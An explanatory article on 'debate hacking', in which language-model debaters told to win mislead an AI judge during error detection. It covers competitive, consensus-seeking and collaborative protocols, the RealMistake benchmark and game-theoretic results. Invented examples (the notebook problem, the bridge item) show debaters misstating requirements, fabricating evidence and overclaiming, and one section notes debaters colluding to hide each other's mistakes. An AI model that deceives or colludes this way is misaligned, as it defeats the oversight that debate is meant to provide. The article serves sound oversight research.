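# Debate hacking: how competition between AI debaters can mislead the judge in error detection

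## How a debate between models is used to find errors

Debate hacking occurs when language models in a debate pursue the goal the rules give them, such as winning, at the expense of a correct verdict. It shows up in error detection, where two models argue over whether another model's answer contains a mistake, and a judge, usually also a model, reads the argument and decides. Debaters told to win may misread the task or claim more certainty than they have, and the judge may then catch fewer errors than one model working alone. Chen, Niu and colleagues named this behaviour in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025, substantially revised in 2026).

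### Why one model checks another

Anyone who relies on a language model needs to find out which of its answers are wrong, and reading them all takes time. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts label 900 model answers as containing an error or not. This took the experts about 90 hours, or six minutes per answer, although the average answer was well under 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model can check an answer in seconds, and a verdict of "error" or "no error" is enough to reject the answer or send it back. AI safety researchers also expect that models will eventually produce work that people cannot judge unaided, and they call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for that purpose in 2018.

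As of 2024, a single model was an unreliable error checker. Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the stronger ones tended to be right when they flagged an error but missed most of the errors. In the most extreme case, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reviewed its own fact-checking answers. Every flag it raised was correct, but it found only 6.8% of the errors. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Listing the option "error" before "no error" raised recall (the share of real errors that a checker flags) on average by 16% with one wording and by 27% with another, though the strongest models' results barely changed.

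Skill at solving problems does not seem to carry over to finding mistakes in someone else's work. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports experiments on incorrect student solutions, including a set of 1,002 attempts at grade-school word problems. The models had trouble locating the first wrong step even when given the reference solution. They did much better when given a corrected version of the student's own solution, presumably because the reference may solve the problem a different way, while with a corrected version the model only has to find where the two differ.

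A second model can help because different models tend to misjudge different answers. Chen and colleagues measure the possible gain with an oracle, a hypothetical judge who always believes the right checker when two checkers disagree. Since only two verdicts are possible, one checker must be right in every disagreement, so the oracle errs only where both checkers err. The gain is the better checker's total mistakes minus the mistakes both checkers share. Suppose two models check the same 140 answers. One gets 40 verdicts wrong, the other gets 50 wrong, and both are wrong on 20 answers. The oracle then makes 20 mistakes, half as many as the better model. In the real data, the oracle could remove more than 30% of the errors for pairs from different developers, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, while two models from one family gained little.

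No real judge is an oracle, and a majority vote falls far short of one. Kamoi and colleagues took the majority of 12 verdicts, from three open models given four prompts each. The vote found 25% of the errors in GPT-4's maths answers. Llama 2 70B, one of the three models, found 75% by itself, and only a slightly larger share of its flags were false alarms. A second checker is useful because it may notice something the others missed, but a majority vote overrules a model that is alone in noticing an error. Debate is meant to let that model explain what it noticed, in the hope that the judge will see that the explanation is sound.

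### Three ways to set up the exchange

Multi-agent debate is the general name for any procedure in which several models exchange arguments before a final answer. Chen and colleagues sort the procedures by what each one gives the models a reason to do:

- In competitive debate (CopMAD in their paper), the debaters hold opposing sides and each tries to convince the judge.
- In consensus-seeking debate (CosMAD), the debaters revise their answers towards agreement.
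- In collaborative debate (ColMAD), which is their own proposal, the debaters hold different sides but have instructions to supply missing evidence and to accept valid points.

Consensus-seeking debate can also introduce errors, which helps explain the appeal of competition. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes groups of models of unequal ability whose accuracy fell as the discussion went on, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' responses. A debater in a competitive debate has to defend its side to the end, so if it starts out right, the judge at least sees the argument for the correct answer.

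### The competitive procedure

Chen and colleagues adapted their competitive debate from a scheme that Zachary Kenton and colleagues published in 2024. Each debate covers one item, which consists of the task given to the original model, the model's answer, and a rule for the verdict: an answer that breaks any instruction or requirement in the task counts as an error.

1. Two models, Debater 1 and Debater 2, each check the answer on their own and write down a verdict with reasons, just as a single checker would.
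2. The protocol gives each debater a side. One must defend "error" and the other "no error".
3. The debaters argue for two rounds. In each round both write a message for the judge, with the messages of earlier rounds in view.
4. A program compares the passages that the debaters have marked as quotations with the text of the task. It labels an exact match as verified and anything else as unverified.
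5. The judge reads the item and the transcript, explains its reasoning, sums up the main evidence and picks one of the two verdicts.

The debate takes place on every item, even when both models gave the same verdict at the start. When they agree, one of them has to argue for a verdict it has just rejected. This ensures that someone argues for the correct verdict when both models were wrong, but also that someone argues for the wrong one when both were right. In the invented figures used for the oracle, both models are wrong on 20 answers and both are right on 70, so the forced debates could correct 20 verdicts and overturn 70 correct ones. How many they actually overturn depends on the judge, but competent models agree on the truth more often than on a mistake, and as they improve, the forced debates put more correct verdicts at risk. The collaborative procedure avoids this problem by skipping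 the debate when the two models agree.

In the main experiments, the judge is the same model as Debater 1. It starts afresh, with its own instructions and no side to defend, but it has the same knowledge and tends to overlook the same things. The order of a pair therefore determines which model judges. In a debate between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the judge is whichever model comes first, so anyone reading the published scores has to check which one it was.

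The judge's instructions are to determine "which debater is correct". Since one debater argues that the answer contains an error and the other argues that it doesn't, this is logically equivalent to asking whether the answer contains an error. In practice, however, the wording invites the judge to compare the debaters' performances, which it can do without checking the answer against each requirement of the task.

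Matching quotations against the task offers some protection. The program will not verify a requirement that a debater has invented, and the judge's instructions include a warning that unverified quotations, including any text in ordinary quotation marks, may not deserve trust. But an exact match proves only that the words appear in the task. The program would still verify the quotation if a debater quoted a requirement correctly but misstated what it demands, or quoted a requirement that the answer meets and left out the one the answer breaks.

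Chen and colleagues set the temperature of all models to 0, so that each model picks its most likely next token and chance affects the outcome as little as possible. A competitive debate between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini used about 11,400 tokens per item. Chen and colleagues give the debaters' full instructions for the collaborative form but refer to the scheme of Kenton and colleagues for the competitive form, so anyone repeating the procedure has to get the exact competitive instructions from there.

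### A maths problem with requirements

Chen and colleagues illustrate debate hacking with a task in which a model must write a maths word problem that meets a list of requirements. The debaters argue over whether the model met them. In the competitive debate, they mislead the judge with overconfident language, such as "fundamentally flawed". Under consensus-seeking rules, they echo each other's opinions without challenging them. When they collaborate, they supply missing evidence, and the judge reaches the correct verdict.

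An invented item of the same kind shows where a judge can make a mistake. Suppose the task is to write a word problem about the price of something, using only whole numbers, with a full solution and no unnecessary information in the question. The model writes that a shop which opened in 1998 sells notebooks at 12 dollars each and that Maya buys 5 of them, then asks how much she pays. Its solution correctly multiplies 12 by 5 to get 60. The response still contains an error, because the year the shop opened is unnecessary information, which the task ruled out.

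The debater for "error" quotes that requirement and points to the year. This takes two sentences, and in the second round the debater can do little except repeat them. The debater for "no error" has more material. It quotes the requirement about whole numbers and shows that the problem meets it, does the same for the price, and works through the solution to confirm the 60 dollars. Then it calls the objection fundamentally flawed. It argues that the year is background that makes the shop more realistic and cannot confuse any reader, and it says that "unnecessary information" obviously means information that gets in the way of solving the problem.

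That last claim is false, because the requirement has no such exception. The debater made it up to support its side. The judge now sees several verified quotations on one side and one on the other, along with a correct solution and a confident account of what the requirement "obviously" means. If it accepts that account, it decides "no error" and misses the mistake. To catch the mistake, the judge only needs to set the arithmetic aside and ask whether the question contains anything a solver doesn't need. The same kind of rhetoric can also cause a false alarm when the problem is sound, if the debater for "error" presents a quibble about style as a broken requirement.

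### RealMistake

The main test of these procedures uses RealMistake, the benchmark that Kamoi and colleagues built from the 900 labelled answers. They wanted mistakes that models make naturally, and they chose three tasks where people can agree whether an answer is wrong. Summarization was unsuitable, for example, because readers disagree about what a summary should include.

The first task is writing maths problems, as in the examples above. To create the requirements, GPT-4 listed properties of each question in an existing collection of exam-style questions, such as its topic, a phrase it contains or the kind of numbers in it. Two to four of these properties became the requirements for a new problem. The second task is fact verification. The model receives a sentence from Wikipedia with excerpts from the web pages that the article cites, and has to check every piece of information in the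 sentence against the excerpts. An answer that reaches the right conclusion but skips one of the pieces counts as an error. The third task is answerability. The model receives a factual question and has to say if it cannot be answered, either because it contains a false detail, often planted by GPT-4, or because it requires knowledge from after a stated date.

Debaters can quote evidence from the text in fact verification tasks. In answerability tasks, however, the decisive fact is usually missing from the text, so a debater has to rely on its memory, and the judge cannot check that memory by matching quotations against the task.

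For each task, the benchmark has 140 answers by GPT-4 (June 2023 version), and about 62% of them contain an error. A second set has 160 answers per task by Llama 2 70B, an older open model from Meta, and about 80% of those contain an error. Most answers in both sets therefore contain errors, which is unlikely to be true of the answers people want to check in daily use.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the answers. They worked from nine pages of instructions and first practised on difficult cases, with feedback, for about two weeks until they applied the rules correctly. One person then labelled each answer and another verified the label. Kamoi and colleagues dropped 3.8% of the cases, either because an annotator chose "not sure" or because the label could not be settled objectively. The rules are strict enough that a single piece of unnecessary information in a generated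 maths question makes the whole answer an error, however good the rest is.

Experts checked 35 answers from each of the six sets to see how well people agree with the labels. They did very well overall, but found only 81.8% of the labelled errors on GPT-4's maths problems. A judge that misses a few errors there is therefore not necessarily worse than a careful human reader.

### Recall, precision and the F scores

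Four numbers describe how well a checker does on such a benchmark. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A checker can buy one at the expense of the other, since flagging more answers tends to catch more errors and to raise more false alarms. The F scores therefore combine the two. With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula is

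F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Setting β to 1 gives F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which weights both equally. Setting it to 2 gives F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), which favours recall. Papers usually multiply the results by 100.

Two hypothetical checkers show how F1 and F2 can differ on the 140 maths answers by GPT-4, 87 of which contain an error. A cautious checker flags 60 answers and is right about 54, so its precision is 54/60, or 0.90, and its recall is 54/87, or 0.62. An eager checker flags 126 answers and is right about 78, which gives a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.90. Both have an F1 of 73, but the eager checker has an F2 of 82 and the cautious one 66. With only 87 errors in the set, each error found or missed changes recall by more than one percentage point, so small differences between two checkers on one task may reflect only a few answers.

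Chen and colleagues report both scores but emphasize F2 because they see a checker's job as finding all the errors. That is reasonable when a missed error does serious damage and a false alarm does little harm. When a person has to review every flag, though, the eager checker's extra flags add hours of work. At the RealMistake annotators' pace, its 126 flags would take more than twelve and a half hours, and the cautious checker's 60 would take six.

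## Why a debater told to win may mislead the judge

Proponents of AI debate hope that competition will keep AI systems honest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's equal loss). The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies will lose to one who exposes the lie, and two debaters who play well will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

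### Why a lie should lose

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and temperature, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case. A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses.

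Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how an honest opponent can expose a lie. Suppose a debater claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. The rules require it to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If the two figures add up to 173, at least one must be false. The opponent points to a false one, the debater has to split that half again, and so on. After ten halvings, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. The method also works for ranges far too large for the judge to count, since doubling the range adds only one step.

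Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can carry out only short calculations can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opposing debater, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers come with a short proof, which probably form a much smaller class.

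A debate needs to end with something the judge can check, as the dispute about primes does. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. They also worry about judges who already believe a falsehood before the debate. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they agree with, so the honest debater may have no argument that such a judge will accept.

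### What assigned sides change

Irving and colleagues list "No one is forced to lie" among their reasons for optimism. In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They may also say that they don't know, if they can defend that against an opponent who says the question has an answer. As a result, "there is no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage partly because it avoids training the systems to deceive.

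The competitive procedure for error detection drops this condition. One of the two assigned verdicts is false on every item, and the debater assigned to it cannot change its answer or admit that it is unsure. In the word problem about notebooks, a debater free to choose could agree that the year breaks the requirement, but the debater assigned to "no error" has to misstate the requirement or draw attention away from it.

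A judge can still reach the right answer when debaters are assigned sides, as they were in an experiment by Irving and colleagues. The debaters could see an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge could not. One debater had to name the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, and the judge, a small image classifier, decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and it had to name its false digit at the start. When the dishonest debater could instead adapt its lie during the game, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

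The digit game used fixed roles as a test. If the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and debaters who can choose their answers should learn to be honest. The harm done by assigning sides therefore depends on how well the judge can see through a false argument. The judge in the digit game had real pixels to go on, whereas a debater in error detection mostly offers words.

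### Payoffs that leave out the truth

Chen and colleagues describe competitive debate with a model from game theory. Debater A argues for "error" and debater B for "no error". Each one's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side:

u_A = P(verdict is "error" | m_A, X₀, M)

u_B = P(verdict is "no error" | m_B, X₀, M)

Here m_A and m_B are the messages that the debaters are about to send, X₀ is the analyses they wrote before the debate, and M is the messages from earlier rounds. The two probabilities add up to 1, so A can gain only what B loses. Neither formula includes the correct verdict, so a debater who wins with a false claim gets the same score as one who wins with a sound argument.

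The judge in the model wants to be right and reasons perfectly. It starts with some odds that the answer contains an error, based on X₀, and updates them by Bayes' rule. For each message it asks how much more likely the message would be if there were an error than if there were none. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the judge multiplies its odds by it. A message that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds as they were. (The formula in the paper counts the starting odds twice, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

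Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and need not be true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to explain when such messages can be informative. Sally's new employer has one demanding job and one easy job to fill, and wants to match the job to her ability, which only she knows. In the first version, Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

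Like Sally in the second version, a debater with an assigned side wants the judge to reach one particular verdict whatever the truth is. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that, in general, if a single speaker always wants the listener to take the same one of two actions, no equilibrium is informative. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

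What remains is a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages have no connection to the truth and the listener ignores them. Neither party has a reason to change, because the speaker can't influence a listener who ignores every message and the listener can't learn from messages unrelated to the truth. Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, including the version of the story in which Sally has no reason to lie. They consider it absurd in that case, because people who share a language normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to deceive them. The existence of a babbling equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that talk will be useless, but babbling becomes a serious prediction when the speaker has a motive to deceive, as a debater told to win does.

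### Proposition 2.4 and its proof

Chen and colleagues apply this reasoning to two debaters in their Proposition 2.4:

V_cop = min_J max_e P(J(X₀, M_e) ≠ Y) = R(X₀)

Y is the correct verdict, and J is the judge's rule for turning the initial analyses and the transcript into a verdict. After the judge chooses a rule, the debaters settle on an equilibrium e, which produces the transcript M_e. The maximum is the error rate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, and the judge chooses the rule that minimizes it. V_cop is therefore the lowest error rate the judge can guarantee, and R(X₀) is the lowest it could reach from the initial analyses alone. According to the proposition, the two are equal, so competitive debate guarantees no improvement over no debate.

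The proof has two halves. First, the judge can always guarantee R(X₀) by ignoring the transcript and deciding from the initial analyses. Second, the judge cannot guarantee anything better. Chen and colleagues argue that debaters of unlimited ability will each make the best possible case for their side, and that the transcript will then be independent of the truth, given the initial analyses. If so, reading it does not change the judge's beliefs.

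They state this independence without deriving it, but it follows from a short argument. Once the judge has fixed its rule, the effect of a message depends only on what the message says, not on whether the answer under review contains an error. Any pair of strategies that is best for the debaters when there is an error is therefore also best for them when there is none. If they argue the same way in both cases, neither would gain by doing anything else, so this is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the judge cannot use the transcript to tell whether there is an error. Since such an equilibrium exists for every rule the judge might choose, no rule guarantees an error rate below R(X₀).

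This step works only if the debaters can make the same statements with the same effect whether or not the statements are true. It fails if the judge can check some of them.

The proposition concerns the worst equilibrium, and there may be better ones, but none helps the judge if both debaters know the truth. They face the same contest whichever verdict is correct, and a zero-sum contest between ideal players has a single value, so the judge will say "error" equally often whether or not the answer is wrong. If the debaters know different things, a debate can be informative despite their opposed payoffs. In a contrived example, an answer is wrong if exactly one of two facts holds. Each fact independently has a 50% chance of holding, and each debater knows whether a different one holds. Both report to the judge once, at the same time. Neither can tell which report would favour its side, so neither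 gains by lying, and if both are honest the judge can work out the correct verdict every time.

### From no guaranteed gain to a loss

Proposition 2.4 does not imply that competition makes the verdict worse, because an ideal judge can ignore the debate and lose only the cost of running it. The baseline R(X₀) is also harder to beat than a single model, because the baseline judge has read both debaters' initial analyses, and an ideal judge should do at least as well with two analyses as with either one. The 2025 version of the paper nevertheless cited the proposition to support the statement that competitive debate can do worse than a single model.

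In the more careful 2026 version, Chen and colleagues now concede that the result describes the worst case, that informative equilibria are possible, and that real judges do not reason like the ideal one. The last concession matters most for explaining a loss, because a judge can end up worse off only by giving some claims more weight than they deserve.

Suppose a judge has read the initial analyses and puts 70% on "error" (odds of 7 to 3). The debater for "no error" then writes a confident denial that contains no evidence. This debater would have denied the error whether or not there was one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 70%. A credulous judge takes the confidence as a sign of knowledge and treats the denial as four times as likely if the answer is sound. The odds of an error become 7 to 12, or about 37%, and the judge decides "no error".

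If the original 70% was accurate, seven out of ten such answers contain an error. A judge who ignores the denial flags all ten, which catches the seven errors and raises three false alarms. A judge who believes the denial flags none and misses all seven errors. Believing the denial therefore raises the number of wrong verdicts from three to seven and lowers recall on these answers from 100% to zero.

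Credulity alone isn't enough to cause this. If the other debater asserts the error just as confidently, and the judge gives that claim the same 4-to-1 weight, the two effects cancel and the judge returns to 70%. The verdict changes only if one side gets more undeserved credit than the other, by a factor of more than 7/3. For a judge who starts at 90%, the factor would have to be more than 9. Competition is therefore most dangerous on items where the judge was unsure to begin with. Competition can also correct a wrong verdict by luck, but if the judge's initial beliefs are accurate, more of its initial verdicts are right than wrong, so persuasion unrelated to the truth will overturn more correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

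One side may get more credit because its debater writes better, or has more to write about, as in the notebook problem. Chen and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that an imperfect judge's verdict depends on the debaters' skill. This explanation is a plausible addition to the model, but the proposition doesn't establish it.

### The ranking of the protocols

Chen and colleagues also use their model to compare competitive debate with the collaborative form. In the collaborative game, a debater's payoff is the information that its message adds about the correct verdict, beyond the initial analyses and the earlier messages. Proposition 2.8 gives the result:

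V_col ≤ R(X₀) = V_cop

V_col is the judge's error rate under collaboration. According to the proposition, collaboration is strictly better than competition whenever the collaborative transcript contains any new information about the correct verdict. According to a corollary, consensus-seeking debate falls between the two.

The comparison is uneven because V_cop assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, while V_col assumes the one that is best. In the example with two facts, a judge without a debate can only guess and is wrong half the time. Competition and collaboration both reduce the error rate to zero in their best equilibria, but competition leaves it at 50% in its worst. The ranking therefore compares competition's 50% with collaboration's 0%.

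The payoffs also explain much of the result. In the collaborative game, the debaters are rewarded for informing the judge, so it is unsurprising that they do. Nobody could give this reward during a real check, because calculating it requires knowing the correct verdict. A more realistic common goal would be for the judge to be right. Farrell and Rabin's point about babbling would then apply to collaboration as well. If the judge expects nothing useful and ignores the debaters, they have no incentive to say anything useful.

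New information does not always reduce the number of mistakes. A judge who is 90% sure of an error says "error" and is wrong 10% of the time. A debate might move its belief to 95% in two cases out of three and to 80% in the third. The average is still 90%, as it must be for a judge who updates correctly, and the transcript contains information. But the judge still says "error" in all three cases. It is wrong 5% of the time in the first two and 20% of the time in the third, or 10% overall, the same as before the debate.

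A debate can reduce the judge's mistakes only if it sometimes changes the verdict. Suppose it moved the judge's confidence that there is an error to 95% nine times out of ten and to 45% the tenth time. The average would again be 90%, but the judge would switch to "no error" in the tenth case, and its error rate would fall to 9%. In the proof of Proposition 2.8, Chen and colleagues show that new information makes the judge more certain in some cases. They leave out the cases where it makes the judge less certain, which can cancel the gain, and they never check that the verdict changes. Their main-text result on consensus-seeking debate does use the condition that the verdict sometimes changes.

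Consensus-seeking debate's place in the ranking depends on a further shortcut. Chen and colleagues compare a single transcript with a shortened version that keeps only the points on which the debaters agree. An ideal judge can't do better with the shortened version, since it could ignore the other points in the full transcript. But debaters who aim for agreement would write different messages from the start, and the proof doesn't cover those.

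Removing the competition can also lead to collusion, a problem the ranking leaves out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) warns that debaters may collude when their rewards are not zero-sum. For example, if both are rewarded when both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes. Zero-sum rewards at least give a debater a reason to point them out.

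### Instructions in place of payoffs

The debate in the main experiments is "zero-sum" only in the debaters' instructions. The debaters are ordinary language models, each prompted to argue an assigned side and convince the judge. They have no payoffs, since winning doesn't change their weights and they get no feedback from one item to the next about which arguments worked.

This limits what the game can explain. An equilibrium describes players who have found their best strategy by reasoning or long practice. A prompted model has done neither and probably draws on what it has learned about how people argue when they want to win. It may exaggerate even when this makes the judge suspicious, or admit a weakness that a player with a real payoff would hide. Chen and colleagues note that developers mostly train language models for tasks the models perform alone, and suggest training debaters with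 a reward for adding information.

People with real incentives don't follow the theory closely either. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. If language models have picked up both habits from human writing, a prompted debater may mislead less often than the game implies, but a judge may also be easier to mislead. Only transcripts and scores can show which effect is larger. Models trained with real rewards for winning are closer to the players in the game, so results for them may not carry over to prompted models.

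### Statements the judge can check

The strongest reason to doubt a general case against competition is that much of what debaters say isn't cheap talk, because a judge can look up a quotation or redo a calculation. Wolitzky separates cheap talk from models with verifiable information, in which the messages a speaker can send depend on the truth. The proof of Proposition 2.4 fails for verifiable statements, such as verified quotations, because debaters can no longer argue in the same way whether or not there is an error.

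Kovařík and Carey study a simple debate in which the correct answer depends on features of the world, and each debater reveals one feature per round. Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate produces the correct answer, because the honest debater can reveal everything relevant by itself. If there is even one more relevant feature than there are rounds, the result can be as wrong as possible.

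Some questions are also harder to argue from one side than from the other. To show that ten conditions all hold, an honest debater has to reveal ten features, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. Arguing for "no error" is harder in this way, because a single broken requirement is enough for "error". If only checkable evidence mattered and debates were too short, we would expect judges to raise too many false alarms. In competitive debate, however, judges mainly fail by missing errors. This suggests that the problem comes less from short debates than from claims the judge cannot easily check, such as the debater's account of what "unnecessary information" means.

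Kovařík and Carey describe misleading arguments that take one move to make and several to answer, which a dishonest debater can use to exhaust the judge's patience. They also note that debaters can make bolder claims when they know that the opponent won't get a chance to reply. In the competitive procedure for error detection, both debaters write their second message at the same time, so neither can answer a claim that first appears there. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this makes a large difference to the outcome, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. When both debaters write at once, the closest equivalent is to change the order in which the judge reads their messages.

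Economists studied competition between interested parties long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined whether a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from the verifiable information provided by parties who want to influence the decision. In general, competition between the parties isn't enough if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision-maker to be sophisticated or already know the subject.

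*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) sums up the central condition for all the information to come out, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Assigning the debaters opposite sides of a yes-or-no question meets this condition on every item. If the answer contains an error, the debater arguing for "error" wants the judge to know, and if it doesn't, the other debater does. The same conflict of interest that makes cheap talk worthless can therefore bring out all the verifiable evidence, even for a judge who isn't very clever.

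The party that wants the truth known must also be able to reveal it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each of which can publish evidence only about its own product. If neither publishes, each sells to 25% of consumers. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. Both therefore stay silent, although each would reach 34% if both published. If each company could also publish evidence about its rival's drug, it would want to do so, and consumers could learn everything.

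When the task is fact verification, either debater can quote an excerpt that hurts the other's case, which is close to the conditions under which competition should help. When the task is to write a maths problem, everyone can check the requirements and the arithmetic, but a debater can still dispute what a requirement means. Answerability questions are the most difficult because the decisive fact may be in only one debater's memory. If the protocol assigns that debater the side the fact would hurt, the debater has a strong incentive not to mention it, and the opponent cannot supply it.

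## Signs of misleading argument in a transcript

In transcripts of competitive debates, Chen and colleagues observed two behaviours among debaters who defended the wrong verdict. These debaters misread the requirements of the task, and they made overconfident claims. The 2025 version of the paper also listed drifting to side points, which is missing from the 2026 version. (The revised list has copying the other debater instead, a habit of consensus-seeking debate.)

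An invented example shows what the three behaviours look like. Suppose the task is to check every piece of information in the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and has eight lanes" against excerpts from two web pages. The model's answer confirms the year and concludes that the excerpts support the sentence, but never mentions the lanes. Under RealMistake's rules, this omission is an error even if the bridge has eight lanes.

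### Misread requirements

Chen and colleagues call this behaviour "fake evidence", but they describe it as misinterpreting what the task demands. In the bridge item, the debater for "no error" might write that the task is to check the sentence's main claim, the opening year. The quotation check can't detect a bad paraphrase, but a reader can by comparing it with the full requirement, which covers "every piece of information" and not just the main claim.

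The debater for "error" can do the same thing. If the answer had covered both the year and the lanes, that debater might object that it doesn't name the web page behind each fact. The reader then has to check the task to see that it includes no such requirement.

Models also misread tasks when they work alone, so a misreading in a debate is not necessarily a result of competition. The analysis that each debater wrote before it had a side to defend helps to identify the cause. If a debater first noted that the lanes were missing and later argued that only the year mattered, the assigned side is the likely reason. If its first analysis already treated the year as the whole task, the debater made the mistake before the debate began. This kind of mistake can mislead a judge just as badly, but changing the debaters' instructions is unlikely to fix it.

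### Overconfident claims

The tone can be stronger than the evidence, as with "fundamentally flawed" in the maths example. In the bridge item, the debater for "no error" might write, "This objection is completely baseless, and any careful reader can see that the answer verifies the sentence." Without the emphasis, all that remains is the claim that the objection is wrong and the answer is right. The protocol assigned the debater this position, and the message contains no reason to believe it.

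Strong language can be accurate. The other debater, for example, would be correct to write that the answer "clearly ignores" the eight lanes. A claim is overconfident only relative to the evidence for it, so a reader has to check the evidence before calling the tone misleading. By then the reader can usually tell whether the claim is right, and the tone adds little information.

### Drifting to side points

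In its second message, the debater for "no error" might show at length that the excerpt about the opening comes from a reliable source and that the date matches exactly. Even if all of this were true and every quotation passed the check, the lanes would still be missing. A point made by this debater is irrelevant if the alleged error would remain even if the point were true. The other debater's criticisms are irrelevant if the faults they describe wouldn't break a requirement. For instance, a complaint that the answer is badly written has no bearing on whether it checked every piece of information.

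The debate format probably causes some drift, since a debater with only one good point still has to write a second message. Drift is also the least well documented of the three behaviours, given that Chen and colleagues no longer list it.

### How well Chen and colleagues document the signs

Besides giving examples, Chen and colleagues scored transcripts against a rubric. Fabricated evidence and overconfidence dominated the competitive debates, and collaborative debates had less of both. They don't say who or what applied the rubric or to how many transcripts, and they give no percentages in the text. In the 2026 version, they also report a separate rating in which "an independent rater" classified the debaters' claims as supported or contradicted. They don't say whether the rater was a person or a model, how many transcripts the rater read or, in the text, what share of claims fell into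 each class.

These details matter because the ratings involve judgement. Rhetoric that misleads a model judging a debate may also mislead a model rating the transcript. A rater who knows the correct verdict can easily call a firm statement overconfident just because it was wrong. A fair comparison also needs the same items under each protocol, but collaborative debates skip the items on which both models agree. On those items, one competitive debater has to argue against its own verdict, so competitive transcripts could contain more fabrication for that reason alone.

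A sign helps someone reading a single transcript identify the wrong side only if it is more common there than on the right side. Chen and colleagues describe the behaviours only for "dishonest" debaters, so their descriptions don't show which behaviours meet this condition. Suppose 80% of debaters on the wrong side use overconfident language, but so do 70% of those on the right side. The likelihood ratio is then 80/70, or about 1.1, and such language should barely change the reader's mind. Suppose instead that 40% of debaters on the wrong side misstate a requirement, but only 5% of those on the right side do. The ratio is then 8, and a reader who began with even odds should be 89% sure that a debater who does this is on the wrong side. These figures are invented, but I expect the real ones to differ in the same direction, because a debater who can point to a requirement that was actually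 broken has little need to invent one.

### Debaters who expect to win

Chen and colleagues found some overconfident claims even in collaborative debates, and they attribute these to a general tendency of language models to express high confidence in claims they cannot verify.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how debaters rate their own chances. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini (which Chen and colleagues also used). In each debate, both sides gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, writing each one at the same time and seeing only the earlier rounds. After every speech, each debater privately estimated its probability of winning as a bet between 0 and 100, and explained the bet.

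The two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, so accurate bets would average 50 in every round. The actual bets averaged 72.9 at the start and rose to 83.3. In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides ended above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, but two debaters can both feel this sure of winning if at least one overestimates its chances.

Prasad and Nguyen repeated the experiment with each model debating a copy of itself, under three conditions:

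| Debaters | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
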